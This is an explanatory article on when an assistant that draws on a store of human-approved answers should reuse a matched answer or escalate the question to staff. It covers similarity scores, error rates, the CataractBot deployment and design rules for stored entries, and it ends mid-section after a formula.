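# When an AI assistant should reuse a human-approved answer and when it should ask a person

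## What it means to reuse an approved answer or ask a person

Many organisations run assistants that answer questions from customers, students or staff. Some of these organisations keep an answer store, which is a collection of past questions, each with an answer that a responsible person has accepted. When a new question arrives, the assistant looks up the most similar question in the store. It can then reuse the stored answer, which means giving it again without fresh human review, or escalate, which means passing the new question to a person. The rule for choosing between reuse and escalation determines how many people get an instant answer, how many of those answers are wrong, and how much work staff have to do.

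Suppose a customer of a streaming service types "How do I pause my subscription?" Software converts the question into a list of numbers and searches the store for the question with the most similar numbers. It finds "How do I cancel my subscription?" with a similarity score of 0.93. The operator has set the threshold, the minimum score for reusing an answer, at 0.90, so the customer receives the approved instructions for cancelling. If the score had been 0.88, the software would have sent the question to a member of staff. The scores are invented, but the pair of questions comes from *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026), which uses it to show that two questions can score as highly similar and still need different answers.

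### From a sentence to a score

The list of numbers is an embedding. An embedding model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns any sentence into a list of fixed length, often several hundred numbers or more, and sentences about similar things tend to get similar lists. It helps to picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For a new question q and a stored question x, with embeddings v_q and v_x, the formula is

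$$\text{sim}(q,x)=\frac{v_q\cdot v_x}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_x\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the similarity. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on the top line. Each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

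Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored question with the highest score. With a few thousand approved answers, a computer can compare the new question with every stored one. Larger systems use a vector database, whose index finds a very close match without checking every question but occasionally misses the closest. Unlike exact text matching, this search can match questions that are worded differently. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which have the same answer.

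The basic rule is to reuse the answer to the nearest stored question h when its similarity to the new question q meets a threshold, sim(q, h) ≥ τ, and otherwise to escalate to a person. In the simplest version, the operator picks τ once and applies it to every question. The formula does not make the score a probability, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that the stored answer has a 93% chance of fitting.

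### Why a close match can carry the wrong answer

The similarity score compares the new question with a stored one, but the person asking needs the stored answer to satisfy the new question in all its particulars. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this difference. Even sentences with opposite meanings don't produce arrows pointing in opposite directions, because embedding models learn what a word means from the words that surround it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason for the high similarity of pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". "Pause" and "cancel" presumably get similar embeddings for the same reason, since both appear in sentences about subscriptions, accounts and billing dates.

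Another reason, from Frias (2026) in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, is that reversing an instruction usually takes one changed word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's test sentences, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement shared about 6%. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness, altered to say "administer", scored 0.96 for similarity to the original. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a negated version of a long sentence about grant funding scored 0.98, higher than a harmless rewording, which scored 0.96.

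No threshold can separate that last pair correctly. If a question the stored answer does not fit scores at least as high as one it does fit, any threshold low enough to admit the good match also admits the bad one. Such cases are common. Schroeder and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong matches across 45,000 prompts and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. A loose paraphrase can also score too low. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What's the word on my dog having honey?", which can fall below a cautious threshold even when the store already holds "Can my dog have honey?"

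Some embedding set-ups can often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two best of the nine set-ups Frias tested ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition, but the results suggest that the choice of embedding model matters a good deal. Even the best set-ups got a sizeable share of the comparisons wrong, and real questions are not matched for word overlap as these were.

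### What the approval covers

One way a reused answer can be wrong is that the stored answer is itself false. Zhang and colleagues describe a store that holds "the Matterhorn" as the answer to a question about the tallest mountain in the Alps, which is actually Mont Blanc. Anyone who asks that question again gets the false answer, even though the question matches perfectly. Human approval is meant to prevent this, and it does as long as the approver was right and the facts have not changed.

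In the subscription case, by contrast, the cancelling instructions were correct and a competent person had checked them, but not as an answer to a question about pausing. Approval of an answer to one question does not extend to every similar question. Each new question needs a separate judgement about whether the approved answer fits, and under the basic rule that judgement depends only on a similarity score.

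Vetted text looks trustworthy wherever it appears. Singh and colleagues at Apple describe a store of curated answers, prepared offline by a larger model, by human review or by both, and argue that each additional reuse of these answers is especially valuable for reliability. That is fair when the stored answer fits the customer's question, but a wrong match gives the customer a polished, official-sounding answer to a different question and little reason to doubt it.

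### Four outcomes and three rates

For each new question the stored answer either fits or does not, and the assistant either reuses it or escalates. That gives four outcomes.

| | Nearest stored answer fits | Nearest stored answer does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant reuses it** | Right reuse | Wrong reuse |
| **Question goes to a person** | Needless escalation | Needed escalation |

Research on semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, uses other names for the same four outcomes. *LLMs for Test Input Generation for Semantic Caches* (2024) counts correct and incorrect hits and misses. *MeanCache* (2024) calls wrong reuse a false hit and needless escalation a false miss, and describes how lowering the threshold increases false hits while raising it increases false misses.

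Three rates summarise the table. Take 1,000 questions, of which the assistant answers 300 by reuse and gets 15 of those wrong.

- Coverage is the share of all questions answered by reuse: 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Caching papers call it the hit rate.
- Precision is the share of reused answers that are right: 285 of 300, or 95%.
- The overall error rate is the share of all questions that receive a wrong reused answer: 15 of 1,000, or 1.5%.

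Overall error equals coverage times the share of reused answers that are wrong (0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015). None of these three rates measures needless escalation. If 100 of the 700 escalated questions had a reusable answer in the store, staff handled those 100 unnecessarily, but the three rates would be the same as if none had. Measuring needless escalation requires a fourth rate, recall, which is the share of reusable matches that the assistant reused, here 285 of 385, or 74%.

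"Error rate" has no settled meaning in this field, so anyone comparing published results has to check how each paper calculates it. Schroeder and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, as do Xin and Abouelseoud. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) divides by released answers only. Its system releases newly generated answers rather than stored ones, but the same calculation works for reused answers. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports precision and recall. If 300 of 1,000 questions get reused answers, an operator who promises "at most 5% errors" may send out 15 wrong answers if the limit applies to reused answers, but 50, or one in six of those reused, if it applies to all questions.

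*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) is unusual in reporting both how often a cache reused answers and how often those answers were wrong. In one deliberately hostile test, Shah changed the numbers in the underlying documents and then repeated earlier questions, so that the stored answers were out of date. A plain similarity cache reused answers for 62% of questions. It gave wrong reused answers to 35% of all questions, so 56% of the reused answers were wrong.

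The two error figures can move in opposite directions. *InstCache* (2024) tested an early cache at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, with a language model judging whether the matched questions were really alike. At the stricter threshold, the share of bad matches among reused answers rose from 29.9% to 33.6%, while coverage fell from 22% to 17.7%. Multiplying the two gives an overall error rate that fell from about 6.6% to 5.9%. The operator of an assistant backed by people needs both figures. Shah's view that the overall rate is the only number an operator can act on seems wrong here, because that rate falls whenever more unmatched questions arrive, even if the reused answers are no better. A customer who has just received an instant reply cares about the chance that this reply is wrong.

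### Where the practice comes from

The idea is older than language models. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. From the 1990s on, FAQ retrieval systems did something similar with text, matching a user's question against frequently asked questions that people had written answers to.

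Current methods for reusing answers come mostly from semantic caching, which is usually traced to GPTCache, open-source software that Fu and Feng (2023) describe in *GPTCache*. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) credits the software with pioneering the approach. GPTCache embeds each question, looks for a similar earlier one and returns the saved answer if the match is good enough. Otherwise it calls the language model and saves the new answer. The aim was to save money and time. A cached answer took about 0.3 seconds, while ChatGPT took an average of 3 seconds.

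In Fu and Feng's first test, 1,000 questions produced 876 reused answers, of which 39 were wrong, a precision of 95.5%. The test was lenient because every question had a true paraphrase in the store, and because ChatGPT graded the results by how similar the two questions were, without checking whether the answer fitted. Fu and Feng acknowledged that the embedding models might be a weak point. They suspected that most had been tuned for search, where a result with the opposite meaning does little harm because the user picks from a list. Such a result matters more in a cache, which returns only one answer.

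### When the fallback is a person

The fallback is whatever answers a question when no earlier answer is reused. In the caching literature it is nearly always a language model, and the evaluations treat the model's answer as correct. Schroeder and colleagues define the "true response" to a question as whatever the model generates, so every question sent to the fallback counts as answered correctly. Cho and Sun use a human expert as the fallback, but they count errors only among answers the machine releases, so a policy of sending every question to the expert scores zero errors whether or not the expert is right.

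People make mistakes too. If staff get 3% of the 700 questions in the example above wrong, they give 21 wrong answers, more than the 15 that came from reuse, but the overall error rate as defined here includes none of them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on when software may process documents unreviewed, has a better formula. For every case sent to a reviewer, it includes the cost of the review and the loss that remains afterward, including loss from the reviewer's own errors and unresolved ambiguity.

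Asking a person is also slow. Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *What Students Actually Ask*, studied a support system for a large online internship programme in India over nine weeks. Queries that administrators answered directly took a median of 47 hours to close. Staff often closed queries in bulk, which inflates such figures, but even the median for routine handling was 6.1 hours. A false miss in GPTCache delays the user by a few seconds, whereas one here can delay a student by most of a working day.

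The same study shows that coverage is hard to pin down once people are involved. Gupta and colleagues report that reusing 114 approved entries handled 871 of 4,093 queries (21.3%). Yet the AI assistant resolved only 148 queries on its own, so most of that reuse went through staff, scripts or the students themselves. Coverage was probably much lower if it includes only answers reused without new human review. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, so it provides no precision figure.

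An assistant's cache automatically stores new answers from the model, but often not answers from people. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a hypothetical company of 500 people whose assistant cannot tell an employee whether parental leave covers adoption. The assistant escalates the question, someone in human resources replies by email, and the employee is satisfied. When a colleague asks the same question three weeks later, the cache still doesn't contain the answer.

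## Building the store of approved answers

The emailed reply about adoption leave can help the next employee only if it reaches the answer store, and a raw copy is rarely fit to reuse. An expert writes to one person, often in a hurry, and may mention that person's name, appointment or circumstances. To make the reply reusable, someone has to capture it, remove the personal details, reword it so that it holds for everyone who might ask, and get a second person to approve the new wording. The entry also needs a record of who approved it and when, whom it applies to, and when it expires.

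### Capturing the reply

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* is a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share. Its remedy for the parental-leave problem is to replace the email with a short, structured question. The assistant sends the human-resources team a message with four parts:

- a question, which explains that the leave policy doesn't explicitly cover adoption and asks whether to treat it like a biological birth
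- three permitted answers, "yes-same", "no-different" and "needs-case-by-case"
- a deadline
- a default, "needs-case-by-case", which applies if nobody replies in time.

In the example, someone on the team taps "yes-same" within thirty seconds. Software then saves that choice with a label for the question type and a reference to the leave policy, so the assistant can answer the next employee who asks.

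Fixed choices make the reply quick to give and easy for software to save correctly. They also make it clear how little the person has approved. Tapping "yes-same" settles whether adoption counts but nothing about fostering or surrogacy, so an entry that covered those would go beyond the approval.

In the example, the saved entry cites an adoption section of the policy as its source, but according to the question, the policy doesn't cover adoption. One person's thirty-second approval has in effect become a rule for 500 employees, so it seems wise to have a second person read the entry first.

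### When nobody replies

If the deadline passes without a reply, the assistant uses the default. This is reasonable for the waiting employee, because "case by case" commits nobody to anything and leaves the decision to a person. But the assistant should not store the default as an approved answer, because nobody approved it. The team may have been busy or away (the deadline in the example, 17 May 2026, is a Sunday).

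A stored default would also keep human resources from ever seeing the question they had missed. When the next employee asked it, the assistant would find an apparently approved answer and would not escalate. CHAP's sample code avoids this by saving a reply only if its status is "answered".

This check matters because silence is common. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, that sent nurse-midwives the questions it could not answer. The nurse-midwives were prompted 6,915 times to take a question and agreed only 1,491 times. An operator who treated silence as consent would have recorded consent for nearly four in five prompts.

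CHAP also distinguishes silence from abstention, where a person replies that they should not be the one to decide. Neither produces an entry, but the assistant should send a reminder after silence and ask a different expert after an abstention. A deliberate tap on "needs-case-by-case" is harder to handle because its status is "answered", so the sample code would save it. The person has approved asking human resources every time, so the entry should trigger escalation rather than send later employees the reply "case by case", which would not help them.

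### How CataractBot collects answers

Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore has used a process similar to CHAP's with real patients. There, CataractBot answers WhatsApp questions from people having cataract surgery and from the relatives or others who accompany them. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes the bot's design and an early trial with 55 people. The underlying software, Build Your Own expert Bot (BYOeB), is open source. Microsoft Research's project page *HealthBots* (2023, updated 2026) lists related bots for cancer and diabetic eye disease.

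The main evidence comes from *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024). Over 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024, 318 patients and attendants sent 1,992 messages to a bot that ran on GPT-4. Five doctors and two patient coordinators, who handle scheduling and other logistics, checked its answers. Current models would probably write better first drafts, so the study is now more useful as evidence about the experts and the store than about the quality of the drafts.

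*Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, by Ho and Jain, gives the example of a patient who asks when she can wash her hair after surgery. The model drafts an answer from a knowledge base curated by hospital staff, and she immediately receives "three days", with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. Her surgeon receives the question and the draft, and is asked whether the answer is accurate and complete. The surgeon taps "No" and types a few characters meaning "two weeks". The model rewrites the correction as a polite sentence, which the patient receives with a green tick.

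If nobody checked a draft within three hours, the bot also sent it to a second expert. Experts took 2 hours 40 minutes on average to check an answer. A senior surgeon then reviewed the experts' corrections, decided which to add to the knowledge base, and edited them where necessary.

The design keeps the work light for surgeons, who may see about 50 patients and perform about 10 operations in a day. To save them more time, the bot does not show them the sentence it builds from their correction. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 of these sentences and found that all reflected the correction properly, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about one in twenty.

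A later experiment at the same hospital group did find errors of this kind. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer common patient questions, sometimes by telling GPT-4o how to change a draft. The surgeons gave 134 instructions, and the model got five wrong. For example, it deleted the second sentence of one answer when asked to remove the third. The surgeons caught such errors because the screen highlighted every change. Hiding the final text may be acceptable for a reply to one patient, but someone has to read the exact wording of text that many patients will receive. In CataractBot, the senior surgeon did this.

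### From one patient's answer to everyone's

The senior surgeon accepted 70.69% of the reviewed corrected answers into the store and left 48.79% of those unedited. The journal version, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), revises these figures to 73.5% and 49.7%. So the surgeon rejected more than a quarter of the answers that experts had supplied for individual patients, and edited about half of the rest.

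Most of the changes added information. The stored answers were on average 84% longer than the experts' original replies, which makes sense because a doctor writing to a known patient can leave out details that a stranger would need. The surgeon generalised 13% of the edited answers by replacing specific dates, times or staff names with wording that suited every patient. A hypothetical reply such as "Come at seven on Thursday and ask for Meena" might become "Come at the time your coordinator gives you".

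Generalising an answer can go too far. One attendant asked what a patient could do while recovering. The expert replied that the patient could read if comfortable with their existing glasses, and otherwise suggested asking about temporary ones at the next check-up. The senior surgeon shortened this to say that the patient could resume reading. The new version is easier to follow but omits a condition that helps decide whether the answer fits. If a condition makes an answer clumsy, moving it into the entry's record of scope would be safer than deleting it.

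Sometimes the surgeon changed the advice itself. An operating doctor told one patient to wait a month before using a sewing machine, but the stored version says around three weeks. The operating doctor never approved three weeks, so the entry should carry the senior surgeon's name. CHAP can enforce this by attaching an approval to a content hash, a short code that software calculates from the exact text. Any later edit produces a different code, so the old approval no longer applies and someone has to approve the new version.

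Approved answers also need to be checked for personal details. CataractBot's designers did not connect it to patient records, partly because language models can memorise personal data and reveal it later. But patients can still type details into their questions, and experts can repeat them in replies. *DILBot*, Jain's slides about later work on the platform, outlines an automated process in which software removes personal information, checks whether the answer would be useful to other people, adds other questions that the same answer might serve, and then checks that the answer is apt and complete for each of them.

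The final check in that sequence is essential because the extra questions, though they increase coverage, are ones the doctor never saw. "Surgery is done. Can I shampoo?" can safely share an answer with the question about washing hair, but "When can I swim?" probably needs a separate one. A person could approve the whole list of questions along with the answer, which would take little longer than approving the answer alone.

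### What the experts' approval was worth

Experts rated 65.60% of CataractBot's answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four, a rise of 19 percentage points. The share of questions the bot answered with "I don't know" fell by about 8 points, so filling gaps in the knowledge base probably explains part of the improvement.

The study had no control group, as Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version. Patients may have asked easier questions towards the end, or the experts may have become more willing to tap "Yes". The experts' approval was a loose measure, because they marked 48 of the "I don't know" replies as accurate and complete. Perhaps they meant that the bot was right to admit it didn't know, but those patients still received no answer.

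More worryingly, Sharma and colleagues found that surgeons may approve advice they wouldn't normally give. When surgeons could edit drafts directly, they left 110 of 144 unchanged. One surgeon would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". One patient may come to no harm from that, but if the draft enters a store, the hospital will give everyone advice that one surgeon merely chose not to correct.

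Drafts are still worth using, because other doctors who did not know how each answer was written rated those that began as drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. The better remedy is to ask whoever approves a stored entry a stricter question, such as "Would you give this answer to every patient who asks?" A surgeon who prefers two weeks would find it harder to say yes to that.

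CataractBot's improvement also provides no direct evidence about reuse. The model wrote a new answer each time, even when it drew on approved material, and experts kept checking answers until the study ended. Sachdeva and colleagues proposed collecting answers that experts had repeatedly approved and giving those to patients directly, but they did not test the idea.

Later versions of the bot do offer earlier answers to new patients. In Ho and Jain's account, when a patient asks about shampoo, the bot says it has already answered a similar question, shows the approved answer, and asks whether it helps. More than 3,000 patients at three hospitals have used CataractBot, with over 10,000 questions answered, but Ho and Jain give no error rate for the reused answers.

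Asking the patient is a sensible way to catch some errors, but a "Yes" shows that the answer is on the right topic and much less about whether it is right for that patient. A customer who wants to pause a subscription can see at once that instructions for cancelling are no use, but a patient cannot tell whether "two weeks" should have been "ten days", or whether the advice was meant for a different kind of operation.

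### Personal replies and duplicates

Some good replies could never enter the store because they depended on individual patients' records. Patients asked when their surgery was, which lens they would receive and what blood-sugar level they should maintain beforehand. Such questions accounted for 29% of the bot's "I don't know" replies. A coordinator can answer them, but each answer is true for only one patient, and often for only a few days.

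Staff never checked about a quarter of logistical answers, compared with just over 1% of medical ones. Much of the backlog came from the rush of questions on the day before surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues also blame a lack of incentive, since correcting a personal answer didn't reduce the next day's work. An operator who tells staff that each reply will save them effort later should expect them to neglect the replies that won't. Personal questions need either a connection to live records or dedicated staff time.

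As the knowledge base grew, several entries came to cover the same question, sometimes with different answers, and questions that the senior surgeon had already rejected came back for another review. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend showing whoever manages the store what it already contains before they add anything. The search that matches new questions to stored ones can also find the existing entries closest to a proposed entry. The approver can then replace an old entry, merge the two, or keep both and record how they differ.

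### When approved answers disagree

The most serious fault began when two doctors gave different advice. CataractBot told a patient that she could wash her hair 10 days after surgery, and one operating doctor approved the answer. Another doctor corrected the same advice to 2 weeks. The senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base, but the earlier advice stayed there too. After that, the bot sometimes answered "10 days", sometimes "2 weeks" and sometimes "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting it to their own preference.

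The answers varied because the model wrote each one from three passages in the knowledge base, and different searches retrieved different passages. An assistant that reuses one stored answer word for word could be just as inconsistent, although it would not blend the two entries into "10-14 days". A search for "head bath" might match one entry and a search for "wash my hair" the other, so patients could get different medical advice because of a chance difference in wording.

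Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate partition of the knowledge base, so that a patient would receive the advice their own surgeon approved. This suits a hospital, where a named surgeon is responsible for each patient's care, and it takes some of the burden off the senior surgeon. It also allows for doctors giving different advice without either being wrong.

Dividing the store by doctor would leave fewer approved answers for each patient. With four operating doctors, as in the study, 100 shared answers would need 400 separate approvals. A new answer from one doctor would help only that doctor's patients until the other three approved it too. Partitions could also make disagreements permanent. If one doctor's advice is out of date, a shared store reveals the conflict, while separate partitions let both versions continue unnoticed. The hospital may not want four versions,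 either. One surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study expected a hospital to want all its doctors to give the same date for a follow-up visit.

Jain's slides suggest attaching dates to experts' edits so that the system can tell new information from old. This is a good way to handle advice that has changed, but it would not settle the head-bath dispute, because both doctors still hold their views. A rule that the newest edit wins would favour whoever corrected the bot last.

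Asking several experts to agree is another option. In the ASHABot study, Ramjee and colleagues required relevant answers from at least three nurse-midwives and settled conflicts by majority vote. Doctors then approved any additions to the knowledge base. The nurse-midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions that the bot forwarded, after an average of about 59 hours. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

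That is far too slow for someone waiting for a reply, but the delay matters much less for the store, because one expert can answer the person who asked and a small group can decide later whether to reuse the answer. Jain's slides describe a faster version for the health workers, in which the question goes to ten nurse-midwives at a time, up to thirty, and the process stops in the fourth hour.

Full partitions seem a poor choice for most operators. Sachdeva and colleagues mention a lighter alternative, a standard answer with blanks that each doctor fills in. The hospital could keep one entry on washing hair, with a blank for each surgeon's number of days, and share everything else. Before allowing a blank, someone with authority over all the doctors should ask why they differ. The blank is justified if the difference reflects a considered judgement about how patients heal, but if it is only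 habit, the hospital should choose one answer. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement on this platform, so the case for blanks rests on the arithmetic and on the hospital's interest in consistent advice.

### What each entry should record

Most of these faults are easier to prevent when the entry holds more than a question and an answer. An entry about washing hair might look like this, with invented details:

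| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When can I wash my hair after cataract surgery? | Shows what the approver was asked |
| Other approved wordings | Surgery is done. Can I shampoo? | Adds coverage without untested matches |
| Answer | Avoid washing your hair for two weeks. | Fixes the exact text approved |
| Scope | Adults after routine surgery at this hospital, without complications | Keeps the conditions that limit the answer |
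| Approver | Name and post of the senior surgeon | Identifies who can settle a dispute |
| Source | Reference to the original conversation, stored separately | Allows checking without copying personal data |
| Approval date | 3 March 2026 | Shows which version of the advice is newer |
| Expiry | 3 March 2027, or when the aftercare protocol changes | Sends the question back to a person when the answer may be out of date |

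Each entry should record the approver's post as well as their name, because people leave and someone else has to take over their entries. The scope should contain only conditions the assistant can check. "Without complications" belongs there only if the assistant can ask the patient or consult a record. Otherwise it should go in the answer, where the patient can read it.

The best time to set an expiry date is at approval, when the expert has the subject in mind and knows what could change it. A calendar date suits advice that ages gradually, but a link to a source document is better for advice that changes all at once. CHAP's parental-leave entry, for example, cites version 3 of the leave policy. When version 4 appears, software can find every answer that cites version 3 and withhold it until someone has reread it.

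## Questions that need a person however close the match

Some questions need a new answer even when they match a stored entry with a careful scope and expiry date. If one patient asks "When is my operation?" and another later asks in the same words, the similarity score is 1.00 but the stored answer is wrong. No threshold can prevent this, so an operator also needs eligibility rules that block reuse for such questions, whatever the score.

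Some rules depend only on the new question, so they can run before the search. Others compare the question with the conditions in a stored entry, so they can run only after the search has found one. The match score is used only to choose that entry, and a high score cannot make up for a failed rule.

### Answers in the asker's own record

A question fails the first rule if two people who ask it in the same words at the same moment need different answers because their records differ. "How much leave do I have left?" and "Why did my payment fail?" both fail, as did many of the questions that CataractBot's patients asked. Reusing an answer to such a question would give one person another's balance, appointment or test result, which is a breach of privacy as well as a mistake.

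A list of the facts that records contain, such as dates, balances and results, is a better starting point for spotting personal questions than the word "my". "How do I reset my password?" has one answer for everyone, while "Is the operation still on for tomorrow?" is personal without using the word. If the assistant can read the live record, it can look up the answer. Otherwise, it should pass the question to a person who can.

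### Answers that depend on the date

Other answers are the same for everyone but change over time. The test is whether the right answer could have been different last month or could change by next month. Instructions for changing a privacy setting are a typical case. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy, safety and security advice, leaves out questions that depend on a particular version of an app or operating system, because menus and features change quickly.

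The right answer can depend on the date a question is about, as well as the date someone asks it. An employee whose child was born last December may come under last year's leave policy. An approved answer that cites the current policy would then be wrong for that employee, even though it is up to date.

An expiry date protects against old answers, but somebody has to decide how long an answer should last. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, offer a method called FreshCache, built for assistants that answer from web pages. It sorts questions into five classes and gives each a half-life, the time in which half of the underlying content is likely to change. For a stored answer of age t in a class with half-life h, the simpler version of FreshCache estimates the chance that the answer is stale as

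$$P(\text{stale}) = 1-2^{-1.5\,t/h}$$

The factor of 1.5 reflects an assumption that finished answers go stale faster than single pages. FreshCache reuses an answer only if the chance that it has gone stale is at most 10%, which limits the answer's age to about a tenth of the half-life.

| Class | Half-life | Longest reuse at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless facts, such as definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
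| Slow, such as company policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Medium, such as financial news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fast, such as live scores | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Real time, such as traffic | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never |

Two days is far too short a half-life for a timeless fact. The half-lives in the table are this short because any change to a page's main text counts, however trivial. A language model classified only 34% of 396 such changes as making the answer wrong, and only 1 of 22 for timeless facts. An operator who copied the table would have staff approving the same answers several times a week. The formula is still useful if the operator bases the half-life on its own records of how often approved answers needed correcting.

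In the main test, 24 hours after the answers were stored, 14.9% of reuses by a similarity cache with fixed expiry times were stale. The formula reduced this to 3.3%, and a small neural network that also used the website and the type of answer reduced it to 0.1%. With the neural network, FreshCache also avoided 97% of web searches, but mostly by reusing lists of pages and writing new answers from them. It reused the answer itself for only 13% of questions (4,131 of 31,201).

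The neural network did much worse on unfamiliar questions. On one outside dataset, it reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were wrong because they were outdated. On another, about sport, finance and current events, it reused almost nothing, while the formula reused answers for 25.1% of questions, and 16.3% of those answers were wrong. Most operators should therefore start with expiry dates and links to source documents, and wait to use learned predictions until they have a long record of their own changes.

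When an approved answer has expired, the assistant can send it, along with the new question, to the person who approved it. If the approver confirms that the answer still holds, that one reply answers the person waiting and renews the entry for everyone else.

### Messages that depend on the conversation

A message fails the next rule if a stranger could not understand it without the earlier messages. Someone booking a cinema ticket might type "Yes, that's right", but the correct reply depends on the film, cinema and time they have already chosen. Without this rule, the assistant could confirm somebody else's booking details.

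In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reply from one conversation could be reused in another that contained an identical message but had a different history. The reused reply was acceptable only 45% of the time for ticket booking and 22% for maths tutoring.

Adding the earlier messages to the embedding still doesn't make it a reliable guide to whether a reply can be reused. Atalar and colleagues took follow-up messages from five collections of conversations, found the nearest match for each in another conversation by comparing both message and history, and had a language model judge whether the matched reply was acceptable. They calculated the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen acceptable match above a randomly chosen unacceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Embedding distance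 achieved 0.62 to 0.74.

A learned risk score did better, at 0.75 to 0.89. It estimates the chance that a reply is unacceptable from 40 features, including how similar the two messages and their histories are, how well the stored reply suits the new message, and how far each conversation has progressed. In customer-service conversations, when at least 80% of reused replies had to be acceptable, the learned score allowed reuse for 13.9% of follow-ups, while embedding distance allowed none.

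That is a real improvement, but an operator could hardly attribute answers to staff when one in five is wrong. In open-ended chat, neither score would let the assistant answer even 2% of follow-ups at that standard. It is safer to rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before searching, so that "And shampoo?" becomes "When can I use shampoo after cataract surgery?" The reply should repeat the rewritten question so that the patient can spot a misunderstanding. If the software cannot produce a complete question, the assistant should escalate and include the whole conversation, because staff who saw only "And shampoo?" could not answer any better.

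### Ordinary questions from people at risk

The hardest cases are questions that look safe but whose right answer depends on who is asking. "Is it all right to skip meals for a day?" has a reassuring answer for most healthy adults and a very different one for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Comparing questions can't distinguish these people, because they all use the same wording.

Real conversations suggest that this is common in health advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses 15,555 health conversations collected from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model first rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies without any information about the user. It then rated the replies in 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About one in four conversations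 first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness conversations, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

Some ratings would have changed by chance, but they fell about three times as often as they rose. The ratings measure risk, not harm, and the users with informative histories asked riskier questions than average. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about answer stores, because their answers were approved for a different person.

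Asking a few questions about the user's health or finances may not give the assistant enough context to advise them safely. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested something close to this with advice from three leading models of the time. For highly vulnerable users, the safety rating of identical advice dropped from 5 out of 7 to 3 once the judge, also a language model, knew their circumstances. The researchers then added up to five personal details to the users' questions, choosing either details people said they would mention or details professionals considered important. Neither set of details fully closed the gap between the ratings.

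Since the danger lies in the answer, the best time to look for it is when somebody approves the entry. The approver can ask whom the answer could hurt. If people will know whether they belong to that group, a warning in the answer may be enough. If a record shows whether they belong, the assistant can check it. If neither is true and the harm could be serious, all questions on the topic should go to a person. That person needs access to the asker's history or time to ask about it, or they will only give the same generic advice more slowly.

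### Comparing the conditions one by one

These rules can share one mechanism if each stored answer comes with a list of what must be true for it to apply. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, built such a system, called SafeCache. Fixed rules extract conditions from the stored answer and its context, such as whom it concerns, whether that person has permission, what state an order or booking is in, and whether the information is private. The same rules extract facts from the new request. SafeCache then finds the fact that best supports each condition, gives the support a score mᵢ between 0 and 1, and averages the shortfalls over all M conditions:

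$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-m_i)$$

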